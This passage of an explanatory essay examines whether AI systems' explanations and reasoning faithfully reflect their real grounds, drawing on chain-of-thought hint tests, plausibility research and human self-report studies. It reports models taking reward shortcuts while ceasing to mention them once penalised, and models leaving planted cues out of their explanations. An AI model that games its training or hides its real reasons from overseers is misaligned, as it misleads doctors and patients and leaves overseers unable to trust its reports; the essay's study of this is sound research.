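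In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. One small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, but OpenAI's experiment found an effect in the same direction. Dragan and Popa cite the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

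### Rewarding explanations that look good

A similar problem could arise if people adopted the explanation standard, because developers would have a strong incentive to train their systems to give explanations that people rate highly. A doctor would probably rate a tidy argument about blood pressure higher than an admission that the system had followed a note in the file. Training on such ratings would teach the system to leave the note out of its explanations, but not necessarily to stop following it. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive the doctor.

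Even a harmless-looking preference for short explanations would often reward the less faithful ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* compared responses that mentioned a planted cue with responses from the same model that did not. The response that left out the cue was shorter 69% of the time for a Gemini model, 73% for DeepSeek's and 82% for a Qwen model.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2025) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or train explanation methods. They cite a review in which it was the most popular of twelve criteria, used in 62 of the 181 papers that measured their methods' performance. In their main example, a system is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible style of explanation leads doctors to accept an extra 5% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong.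 Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would accept 50 more, including five that are wrong.

The other 45 are right, so patients might be better off overall if the doctors would otherwise have chosen worse doses. But the doctors could get the same benefit by trusting the system more often. The explanations have not helped them identify the five mistakes, and may have hidden signs that would have made them check more carefully.

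Jin and colleagues accept that developers can legitimately make explanations more plausible by improving the model's reasoning. For example, a developer could train a model to rely on the same features of a scan as a radiologist, and its explanations would become more convincing because its reasons were better. This is harder with a superhuman system, whose advantage may come from features that no radiologist knows about. Kirchner and colleagues used another safeguard in their school-maths experiment. They rewarded the helpful model for a convincing solution only if it was also correct, which requires questions with known answers.

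### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of AI explanations can reply that human experts' explanations are not faithful either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when they explained their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

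This is much like a hint test, and the shoppers failed it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, instead of by observing their own thinking. A doctor who says she chose a dose because of a patient's blood pressure might really have been influenced by the last patient she treated. Patients trust doctors anyway, so demanding more of an AI system may seem unfair.

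The reply works against anyone who would trust only sources whose explanations are faithful, since that rule would exclude doctors. It gives much less support to the explanation standard. If patients are right to trust doctors whose stated reasons may be inaccurate, their trust must depend largely on something else, which an AI system may lack.

People know more about how other people go wrong than about how AI systems do. A patient can guess that a doctor might be tired, reluctant to admit a mistake or influenced by a drug company, and can ask for a second opinion. Jin and colleagues point out that people normally assume an explanation is connected to the speaker's real grounds for a decision, and that good reasons accompany good decisions. They know from long experience roughly when to doubt this in a person, but have little such experience with AI systems. Although models learn from human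 writing and may share many human weaknesses, few doctors would think to ask whether a system had been influenced by a run of examples whose answer was always A.

Doctors also have a record of supervised training and practice. An AI system can build a track record too, so this difference need not last where people can eventually check the answers.

Accountability is harder to replace. A doctor who invents a justification can lose her licence or have to defend her justification in court, which gives her a reason to be honest, although it can't make her report an influence she is unaware of. A model has no licence to lose, but a court can hold the hospital or the developer responsible, which gives them a reason to test the model's explanations. Penalising the model itself during training is riskier, because in Google's training run the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often without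 making it take fewer.

One doctor's unreported habit affects her own patients, whereas an AI system's could affect patients in every hospital that uses it. But researchers can study the AI system's habits much more easily. They can give it the same patient's notes hundreds of times, with and without a colleague's opinion, and measure how much the recommended dose changes. A doctor would remember the patient, so they can't test her this way. A hospital that ran such tests might learn more about what its AI system leaves out of its explanations than it knows about what its staff leave out of theirs.
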